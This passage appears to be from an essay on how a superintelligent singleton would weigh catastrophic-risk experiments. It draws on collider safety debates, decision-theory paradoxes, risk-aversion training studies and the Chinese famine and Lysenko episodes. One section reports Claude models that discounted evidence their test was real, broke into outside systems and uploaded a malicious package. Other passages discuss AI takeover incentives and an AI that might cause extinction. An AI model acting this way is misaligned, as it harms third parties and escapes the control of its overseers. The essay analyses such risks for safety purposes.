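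The harm came from the fallout, which exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb with the expected yield would also have contaminated the islands, because its cloud would still have been enormous. The planners had decided not to evacuate the nearby atolls, partly because a 10-megaton test in 1952 had left puzzlingly little fallout. They had allowed for a large error in the yield, but they relied too heavily on that one test when they judged the danger from fallout.

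### A chain of corrections

The main argument that particle colliders are safe is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. This argument has needed several corrections. In 1999, physicists reviewing the Brookhaven collider used the Moon's survival to put an upper limit on the risk from strange matter. Under one set of cautious assumptions, they could only show that ten years of operation had less than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. They described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

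Kent suggests how the physicists might have come to say this. On those assumptions, the Moon had been through the equivalent of about 10,000 runs of the collider. If every run were fatal, the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if each run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being fatal, the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. After Kent's criticism, the physicists withdrew the reassuring description. Kent later corrected his own published paper, which had doubled one of their figures.

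Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region every 10,000 years, anyone still alive would see a planet with a long and peaceful past. They based their own limit on the Earth's late formation. If catastrophes strike a region once every τ years on average, its chance of being intact t years after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, few observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They also took from the Brookhaven review that nature would cause such disasters at least a thousand times as often as a collider, which put the collider's risk below one in a trillion per year.

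In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent pointed out that most of these catastrophes cannot harm a planet before it exists. A black hole that passed through the area before the solar system formed would probably be long gone. In that case, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it forms, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate of catastrophes. Vacuum decay is an exception, because an early bubble would have ruined the region permanently.

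In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes. This version applies the formation date only to vacuum decay. For strange matter and black holes, it relies on the other planets in the solar system, whose gravity shows that they are still intact. Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, because the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions supported only a factor of ten. A factor of ten would raise the limit on the risk to one in ten billion per year. The extended version keeps the factor of a thousand but presents it as an assumption.

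The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published. Nobody has found that any of these errors hid a real danger, but careful specialists had missed them, and the people who caught them had not written the original arguments. A singleton would have to find such errors in its own work.

### How small the risk must be

Kent thinks physicists have accepted risk limits that are much too high. One group described a limit of two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life as safe. With six billion people alive at the time, that limit allows for up to 120 deaths on average. Kent doubts that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public.

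To find a better standard, Kent turned to British rules for storing radioactive waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident, one that might kill about five people, until it was below one in a million per year. If society is at least as careful about each of six billion lives, the limit for an accident that kills everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent also made a rough estimate that includes future people. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century, 10¹⁷ lives would be at stake, and the limit would be about 10⁻²² per year.

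Kent admits that counting future lives in this way is controversial. He also considers the objection that he has left out the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. He thinks these benefits could justify taking a risk but not calling it negligible.

No single argument of ordinary quality could meet even the looser of his limits, a total risk below 10⁻¹⁵. If an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in a trillion. It is hard to see how anyone could justify so small a number without a second argument.

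### What a superintelligence could improve

Suppose the theory, the model and the calculation behind a safety argument each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The argument then has about a 0.3% chance of failing. If a superintelligence cut the chance of a calculation error to one in a billion and the chance of a model error to one in 100,000, the argument would still have about a 0.1% chance of failing, nearly all of it because the theory might be wrong.

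A superintelligence could plausibly achieve the first of these reductions, because a proof checker can confirm every step of a long derivation. A thirty-step argument would then be hardly more dangerous than a short one. The main remaining danger is that the singleton has proved the wrong theorem for its needs, which is a model error.

Better modelling should help a great deal too. The designers of Castle Bravo modelled some reactions very crudely, while a superintelligence could include far more processes and try thousands of models to see which assumptions mattered. But the simulations that Bates and Chadwick used also draw on decades of measurements that nobody had in 1954. A superintelligence with only the data of 1954 would have done better than the designers but might have been unable to predict the yield precisely.

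Some assumptions that experts have long accepted are false, and AI can discover this by thinking alone. Computer scientists had relied on two such assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard. Under the 3SUM hypothesis, the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero grows essentially as the square of the list's length. Under the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, the time needed to find the shortest route between every two points in a network grows essentially as the cube of the number of points. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both hypotheses. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995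 for shortest paths.

A superintelligence could probably find other false assumptions of this kind, perhaps including some in its own safety arguments. How much such a discovery matters depends partly on the size of the error. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the work by only about 1%, if everything else stays the same. A safety argument that relied on the old exponent might still hold, but it would fail if it needed that exponent to be exactly right.

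Those questions were mathematical, so answering them required no experiment. In physics, a safety assessment may depend on what the experiment is meant to find out, as Johnson (2017) points out in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. For example, the danger from a stable black hole made by the LHC would depend on how many dimensions space has, which the LHC might help to discover. By one analysis, such a black hole might consume the Earth in 300,000 years if there is one extra dimension, but would take billions of years if there are several more.

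The safety case for the LHC changed repeatedly as theories changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might. A 2003 safety report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, but a pioneer of that theory questioned it the following year. The next major analysis, in 2008, added evidence from old stars. A superintelligence might have gone through these stages in an afternoon, but it could not have confirmed by thought alone that black holes evaporate.

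A superintelligence could sometimes find a theory's weak points in existing evidence. In 1895, before anyone knew about radioactivity, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry showed that Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age could be much too low if heat moved more easily through the Earth's interior than Kelvin had assumed. A superintelligence would probably have noticed this at once.

The singleton could also approach a dangerous experiment gradually. Kent suggests that Brookhaven could have begun with a cautious programme to test the new physics. This works if the danger increases smoothly, because early results give warning. But vacuum decay has a threshold, and any bubble below the critical size collapses harmlessly. A thousand safe experiments would therefore be little evidence that the next one was safe, unless the singleton could measure the properties of the small bubbles and calculate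 the threshold.

### When a capable system ignores the evidence

A superintelligence also has to pay attention to the evidence it already has. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

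The models argued that an attack could do no harm because nothing around them was real. In the formula, that made P(X | A) zero, so all the risk came from the chance that A was false. A model that was 99% sure it was in a simulation should still have expected one attack in a hundred to hit somebody's real computer.

The people who set up the tests made the first mistake, and a superintelligence might be much better at recognising its situation. But these models were highly capable, and they had the evidence to correct their own mistake. A singleton that rehearsed its decisions in simulation could make the same mistake. It might also dismiss a surprising measurement because it was confident in its theory. Outsiders could discover the models' break-ins afterwards, but an experiment that destroyed the singleton's domain would leave nobody to discover the error.

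### Would this forbid everything?

According to Ord and colleagues, this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. They argue that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

The reply is convincing for pencils. A physics experiment is different if there is a specific way it could cause a disaster and no comparable danger in not running it. But sometimes not running it is dangerous too. If a singleton might learn from an experiment how to repair a fault in its own machinery, it should apply the formula both to running the experiment and to not running it, and allow for errors in both arguments.

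Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take reported risks at face value, the estimate in the original example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### How independent arguments help

The risk from flawed arguments never disappears, but further arguments can make it much smaller. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the flaws contribute a total risk of one in a billion.

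Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 study of black holes at the LHC for working in this way. Its first argument was that small black holes would evaporate, as several different theories predict. Even if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or have already destroyed certain old stars. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed.

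The benefit falls quickly if the arguments share a weakness. If 5% of each argument's chance of failure comes from a cause that would defeat both, the chance that both fail is about 51 in a million. The risk in the example then rises from one in a billion to about 51 in a billion. Kent notes that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strange matter are not independent, because interpreting the astronomical evidence also requires theory. Johnson adds that all five members of the LHC's safety group came from CERN's own theory division.

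A singleton that wanted the results of an experiment would also write the safety arguments and decide whether those arguments were good enough. It could build a separate system to assess the danger from the raw measurements, without the singleton's theories. That might expose errors in the singleton's models and some of the assumptions it had stopped questioning. But neither system would have measurements from conditions that nobody had yet created.

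## How much risk a superintelligence would accept

A superintelligence that knew an experiment had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything would still have to decide whether the possible gain was worth the risk. Greater intelligence would help it estimate the chance and the gain, but the decision also depends on its goals. Two superintelligences with the same evidence but different goals could reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

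### Why huge stakes favour waiting

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10¹³. If each star powered computers that performed 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives per century. Every second of delay would then lose about 10²⁹ potential lives.

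Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of even one billion years is ten million years, so he holds that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The argument assumes that a life counts equally whenever somebody lives it. Bostrom notes that anyone who cared mainly about people already alive would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die of old age during the delay.

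A singleton has no rival that could get ahead while it waited, but waiting does have a cost. The universe's expansion is accelerating, and even a signal sent today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. Measured against the galaxies, this limit moves inwards by about one light-year per year, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about

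3 / 16,500,000,000

or one part in 5.5 billion. A ten-million-year delay would put about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies out of range. If this were the only cost, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of about 55 million years. A singleton might not have to pay even this to postpone an experiment, since it could keep settling galaxies in the meantime.

The dangers a singleton already faces could make waiting much harder to justify. If it has a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing for some other reason, it would have only one chance in 22,000 of surviving a ten-million-year wait to run the experiment. It would then be worth waiting up to about 10,000 years to make the experiment one percentage point safer. Waiting also helps only if the singleton learns something new about the experiment, because otherwise the risk would be the same at the end.

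### Doubling until nothing is left

Suppose an agent's utility grows in proportion to its resources. Somebody offers it a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling everything it has and a 40% chance of losing it all. On average it will end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it started with, so it should accept. If it wins, the same calculation applies to the next round, and it should accept again. After n rounds,

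expected resources = 1.2ⁿ × the starting amount

chance of having anything left = 0.6ⁿ

After 50 rounds, the expected value is about 9,100 times the starting amount, and the chance of having anything left is about 8 in a trillion. The expected value is so high because an agent that won every round would have about a million billion times its starting amount. The agent calculated every probability correctly, and each decision was right by its own standards.

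People can protect themselves in favourable gambles by staking only part of what they have. An agent that staked a fifth of its resources each round would typically have about 2.7 times its starting amount after 50 rounds. But an agent can't stake only part of the domain on an experiment that could destroy all of it.

Bostrom's argument and the doubling game both multiply probabilities by values, but they lead to opposite conclusions because the possible gains differ. Hurrying gains little in Bostrom's comparison because it brings much the same future slightly sooner, while winning the doubling game makes the future larger. After about 43 doublings, a singleton that started with one star would control as many stars as Bostrom's supercluster contains, and it would eventually run out of galaxies. It might then have little reason to gamble, unless it saw some chance that unknown physics would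 allow more.

### The case for fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any certain modest good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε is better than getting v for certain. In the paper's main example, a fanatic choosing between two charities would fund research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future, rather than malaria bednets that will certainly save a life.

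Most people find it absurd to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but that choice is hard to avoid. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering new swaps, each for ten times as many years and 99.9% of the previous chance of working. Each trade seems excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

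Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept at least one of three unattractive positions:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness, means accepting a series of trades like this to the end.
- Timidity means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

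The proof uses the devil's method. If a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it, a series of steps, each better than the one before, leads from a certain good to an almost hopeless gamble. If "better than" is transitive, that gamble must be better than the certain good.

Wilkinson's first argument uses a similar chain, but he accepts that a critic might reject one of the links. His next argument relies on what he calls Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying every outcome of two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. Suppose that some certain good is at least as good as an ε chance of any prize. If a smaller certain good is worse than such a gamble, then scaling up both sides reverses the ranking, which violates the principle. If no certain good is worse, however trivial, then there must be two almost identical probabilities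 between ε and 1 such that no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

His third argument starts from the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome should not change how the options rank. Nothing anyone does now can change what happened in ancient Egypt, so it should not affect which charity is better. Wilkinson argues that those who reject fanaticism have to let such remote events matter.

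These arguments are strong, but they concern moral value itself. Wilkinson accepts that a hundredth dollar or apple can be worth less than the first, because dollars and apples are only useful for getting other things, and the same is true of energy. A singleton could accept all his premises and still refuse to gamble for energy if extra energy would bring it little more of what it ultimately valued.

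The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to long-shot gambles because people live only once and don't have time for the gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that many separate agents make moral decisions, and if they all take such gambles, some will eventually pay off. This reply works less well for a singleton. It depends on the other agents being able to continue after one loses, but when a singleton loses its whole domain, nobody there can try again.

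### What each position costs

Fanaticism also leads to difficulties. In the St Petersburg game, somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each of the infinitely many results adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. An agent that valued dollars in proportion to their number would rather play again than keep any prize it had won. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory has a version of this problem unless it violates an even more basic principle, that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. On weak further assumptions, a fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

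An agent can avoid fanaticism by having bounded utility, meaning that no prize can be worth more than a fixed maximum. Making each extra unit worth less than the last is not enough. Logarithmic utility, for example, grows more and more slowly but without limit, so a large enough prize could still justify a gamble with a tiny chance of success.

Bounded utility can produce extreme caution. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, an agent chooses between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion happy years is already close enough to the maximum utility, the agent gives up a chance of the far longer life to avoid the risk of one extra second of misery. Bounded utility can also favor long shots. If the world is almost certainly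 near the maximum utility, improving everyone's life adds almost nothing. It may then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the history books are false and the past was terrible.

Another possibility is to ignore tiny probabilities. The simplest version fails because every outcome may have a tiny probability if the agent describes outcomes in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a version that ignores the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a good enough outcome can still outweigh any certain good. Also, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

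This method has a more serious fault for a singleton, because it ignores tiny chances of ruin as well as tiny chances of a prize. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything would count as safe. If the singleton judged a million different experiments of this kind separately, it would approve and run them all, with only a 37% chance of surviving. It could avoid this by judging the whole series as one gamble, but it would need to know how many experiments it was going to run.

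Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He considers the objection that this rule would prohibit almost anything, since somebody can always claim that a disaster would be enormous. He answers that in practice people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. A superintelligence running the world alone would have to judge that expertise itself, and the experts might be its own subsystems.

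Beckstead and Thomas do not examine non-transitivity in depth. Its best-known problem is that an agent with circular preferences might pay a little for each of a series of trades and end up with what it started with.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can do without decision theory when it gives bad results, as they did for nearly all of history. This is reasonable advice for a person with good judgement. But the designers of a superintelligence would have to give it that judgement, and it would need some way to recognise a bad result before acting on it.

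A singleton that was unsure which of these views was right might become fanatical anyway. Many philosophers think such an agent should weight each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is correct. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under this approach, any confidence in fanaticism, even 1%, makes the agent fanatical, because the fanatical theory assigns such enormous value to its preferred gambles.

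### One experiment under different goals

An experiment might have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the singleton and its whole domain, and a 1% chance of revealing a way to multiply the singleton's energy supply by a thousand, perhaps by drawing energy from a bubble of new vacuum. If neither happens, nothing changes. The one-in-a-million estimate already allows for errors in the safety argument.

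If ruin has a utility of zero, the singleton should run the experiment when

0.01 × (utility gained by success) > (chance of ruin) × (present utility)

The table applies this to several goals. Its entries for the two bounded goals are based on the assumption that a thousand times as much energy would bring the singleton almost to its maximum.

| How the singleton values energy | Highest chance of ruin it would accept | Decision at one in a million |
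|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount, without limit | 99% | Run it |
| By the logarithm of the amount | None | Refuse |
| Bounded, now at half its maximum | 1% | Run it |
| Bounded, now at 99.9999% of its maximum | 1 in 100 million | Refuse |
| Already has all it can use | None | Refuse |
| Needs ten times as much to achieve anything | 99% | Run it |

A singleton whose utility is linear in resources would accept a 99% chance of losing everything for a 1% chance of multiplying its resources a thousandfold, because the expected result is ten times what it has. A singleton with logarithmic utility would refuse any risk of total loss, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A singleton with bounded utility would be cautious about this gamble only if its utility were already close to the maximum.

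An easily satisfied singleton is cautious once it reaches its target, because more energy would gain it nothing. Until then, it has nothing to lose and may gamble recklessly to get there. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, 2026) proposes giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, which might free them to help with safety work that is hard to check. That could remove the motive for such gambles, but only if the singleton's goal can be fully satisfied. "Keep ten billion people comfortable" might qualify, but "Make as sure as possible that they are always comfortable" would not, because more energy could always provide a little more protection.

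Discounting the future does not change the table if both the gain and the ruin would begin immediately and last forever, since it shrinks both equally, but it does change how long the singleton will wait. If the first singleton in the table could remove the one-in-a-million risk by postponing the experiment for further study, it would wait up to about 100 years if it gave equal weight to the next billion years, but only about five minutes if it discounted the future by 1% a year. Discounting also makes distant disasters seem unimportant. At 1% a year, a disaster 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/22,000 as much as one today, so the singleton might knowingly accept a source of energy that would eventually destroy it.

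A singleton that valued its own survival would have another reason to refuse this experiment, because ruin would destroy it too. But if an experiment endangered only the people it governed, a singleton that cared only about its own survival would accept the danger if the energy helped it last longer. One that cared only about those people might risk itself for their benefit. A singleton short of energy might also gamble to survive.

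Not every singleton that cares about outcomes regards ruin as the worst one. Thornley and MacAskill (2026) warn in *Risk-Averse AIs* that a risk-averse AI devoted only to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny chance of an even worse future. Such a singleton might see an experiment's chance of causing ruin as a reason to run it.

### Risk attitudes in current AI models

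*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) notes that some studies of how language models choose between gambles found risk aversion and loss aversion much like people's, while others found models more rational than people or less consistent. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that models made reasonable decisions in simple situations and did worse in complex ones.

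A model can give a cautious answer without having a stable preference for caution. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected prize. When the setting allowed some randomness in the answers, 26 gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. People also offer small amounts. Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes its expected prize $21, and 26 of the models followed the expected value. Many thus offered more for the version with smaller prizes. They apparently calculated the expected value when it gave a usable number and otherwise gave an answer that sounded sensible.

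*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared conversational models with models trained to reason at length. The reasoning models chose more rationally, and their choices depended less on whether a question described the outcomes as gains or losses. Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to be a key factor. If this continues, a superintelligence may be very consistent, but an agent can consistently pursue any of the goals in the table.

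### Training AI to avoid risk

Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, as a safeguard in case their goals turn out wrong. A misaligned AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount, and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would rebel unless people offered it more than half the universe. A sufficiently risk-averse one would settle for a small but more reliable payment. Thornley and MacAskill suggest the utility function

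u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with this function would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. Its choices would not depend on how rich it already was or on unrelated events elsewhere, so it would avoid at least the simplest version of Wilkinson's problem with ancient Egypt. Too much risk aversion could backfire, however, because the AI might steal $10 with near certainty when it could have earned more by cooperating.

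Developers can safely train a model to avoid risk only on small gambles, but the dangerous decision would involve enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to such stakes. According to the LessWrong post *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, the training gambles had prizes of up to $100. When the stakes were astronomical, the untrained model chose the safe option 2% of the time, and the best training methods raised this to about 70%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this is not yet reliable enough for a failsafe. A failure rate of about 30% would be too high even for a single choice, and a singleton might face thousands of these choices.

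In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave as if a written description of a risk-averse character applied to them. On the main test, this worked much better for Google's Gemma models than for Alibaba's Qwen models. Describing what kind of agent the model was ("I am risk-averse") worked better than giving it procedures to follow. The largest Gemma model became too cautious and turned down favourable gambles near the point where it should have been indifferent. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. In a singleton, this could undo some of the benefit, because an impatient agent has less reason to wait for a safety check or to worry about a disaster a thousand years away.

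These experiments show that training can change how fairly small models answer questions about gambles. Dhoot and colleagues' largest model had 31 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None of the models faced a real gamble over anything as large as a planet. A superintelligence might have learned its goals in a completely different way, or changed them since.

The proposal is also meant for AI systems that people can still pay and that might fail if they rebelled. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it would not restrain a system that was almost certain of success, and a singleton has already succeeded. If a singleton still had the utility function they propose and cared about nothing else, it would refuse to risk everything for more energy. But it would hardly mind losing nearly everything, because $2,000 worth of resources would still give it all but about two billionths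 of its maximum utility. It could therefore accept an experiment that was likely to destroy the rest of its domain.

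## Errors of human governments that nobody could correct

A decision-maker with wrong facts can take an enormous risk without meaning to. No government has ever been a singleton, but some have silenced nearly everyone at home who could have corrected them. Two well-documented examples are the Chinese government during the famine of 1959 to 1961 and the Soviet government when Trofim Lysenko controlled the country's biology.

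### The Chinese famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. The government merged farms into huge communes, and about a fifth of agricultural workers left farming. Mao made senior colleagues who had urged caution confess their mistakes openly and promoted his supporters.

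Local officials responded by competing to report implausibly large harvests, as Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) describe in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed to have grown about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare, close to today's world record. By September one reported rice yield from Guangdong was about 450 tonnes per hectare, roughly sixty times what Chinese farmers harvest now. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated their 1958 output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

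Leaders in Beijing knew that officials were exaggerating the harvest but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, allowed for this and estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. Believing that China had grain to spare, Mao proposed planting less. In 1959 the area sown with grain fell by about 10% and the harvest by 15%, yet China exported more grain that year than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

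The Party's leaders had a chance to change course when they met at Lushan in July 1959. According to Teiwes and Sun's *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959*, Mao at first seemed ready to modify the policy significantly. Then the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the Leap and the false reports. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference*, Mao (1959) told officials to listen to criticism, but also argued that the state would collapse if newspapers printed bad news every day. He warned wavering colleagues that they were only "thirty kilometres away from the rightists", and Peng lost all his posts.

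In the campaign that followed, the Party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and it later admitted that 70% of the labels were wrong. Bernstein (2013) gives these figures in a review of *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of archive documents. The documents also show how local authorities kept the truth from their superiors. For example, a propaganda official in Guizhou wrote to Mao about false output figures and mass starvation, but somebody intercepted the letter and the official ended up doing hard labour.

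The Chinese state took grain from the countryside each autumn to feed the cities, export and store. In the 1959–60 season it took 39.7% of the crop and, even after reselling some to rural areas, kept a record 28%. Deaths peaked in the spring of 1960. That October Mao received a report that hunger and violence had killed over a million people in Xinyang prefecture, about 14% of its population. He sent investigators into the provinces and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. In 1961 the government imported 5.8 million tons of grain and abandoned most of the Great Leap Forward.

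### Why the best farmland suffered most

Estimates of the death toll from China's Great Famine run from 16.5 to 45 million, partly because the records are poor and partly because researchers must estimate how many people would have died anyway. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside as a whole still had enough food after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. About 2,300 calories a day remained for each rural person, nearly three times what they estimate was needed to prevent mass deaths. Mortality was higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years.

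They argue that the state fixed each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. The table gives an invented example in kilograms of grain per person. The state plans to leave everyone 200 kilograms, but every region's harvest is 20% smaller than expected.

| | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
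| State's quota | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 320 | 200 |
| Left to eat | 120 | 150 |

The productive region grows more grain but ends up with less to eat. Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism caused 32 to 43% of the deaths. Their main sample covers 19 provinces. Officials had falsified harvest figures, so Meng and colleagues checked the result by reconstructing production from weather and soil data.

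Fan and colleagues object that the quota system had not always been rigid. After floods in 1954, the government cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent it grain. They think Beijing failed to do the same in 1959 because it did not know about the shortage. To test this, they compared how much grain Beijing required each province to send elsewhere with how much provincial officials sold back to hungry villages. The provinces were already selling more grain back to the worst-hit areas in 1959, but Beijing did not start to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

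This is good evidence that the provinces acted on the famine long before Beijing did, but weaker evidence that Beijing was ignorant of it, because a government that knew and did not care would have acted just as late. Dikötter says in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and still pushed for more grain. Zhou argues in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016) that the authorities purposely ignored the Leap's failure. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), also by Bernstein, takes the position in between, that Mao condemned the abuses in late 1958, after they had caused starvation, but wilfully ignored what he had learned when he revived the Leap after Lushan.

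Bernstein's account seems the most plausible. In the spring of 1959 Mao was worried that 25 million people might starve, so he can't have been completely ignorant. But a government would probably not reduce planting unless it believed in the surplus. Mao probably had enough information to suspect a disaster, and he had made it dangerous for anyone to tell him how large it was.

### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

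Lysenko was an agronomist who became famous in the late 1920s for vernalisation, a method of chilling moist seeds so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. He claimed that it greatly increased yields and that plants could pass on the changes it caused to their offspring. He came to reject the existence of genes. Much of his evidence came from questionnaires that he sent to collective farms, whose managers had good reason to report success. Few of the farms had planted a proper comparison plot.

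Soviet agriculture was in crisis after the state forced peasants into collective farms. Geneticists said breeding better crops would take many years, while Lysenko promised results in two or three, and Joseph Stalin backed him. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed Lysenko. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet agricultural academy that the Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited. Officials then closed genetics laboratories, dismissed their staff and removed genetics from courses. Some geneticists publicly renounced their own work.

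Stalin died in 1953, but Lysenko remained powerful for another decade. About 300 scientists signed a letter against him in 1955, and he lost the presidency of the academy the next year. But the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also liked Lysenko's promises of quick results, and Lysenko got the post back in 1961. Physicists were among his most effective opponents. They could speak more freely because the state needed them for nuclear weapons, and they sheltered some geneticists in their own institutes.

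Lysenko finally lost power after Khrushchev's colleagues removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Inspectors visited Lysenko's experimental farm the following year and found that he had misrepresented his results. By then, genetics had been officially banned for sixteen years, and Lysenko had campaigned against it for about thirty. Scientists had a strong case against him all along, but it had little effect while the country's leader supported him.

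The error had also spread to China. Lysenko held that plants of the same species do not compete, and during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese planners told communes to plant seedlings far too close together. Many of the plants died.

### Why bad news arrives late

In both countries a leader adopted a mistaken plan and rewarded people who said it was working. Subordinates who reported failure could lose everything. No independent newspaper or rival office could publish a different figure, so the correction came after most of the damage. China had also banned private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial offices to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

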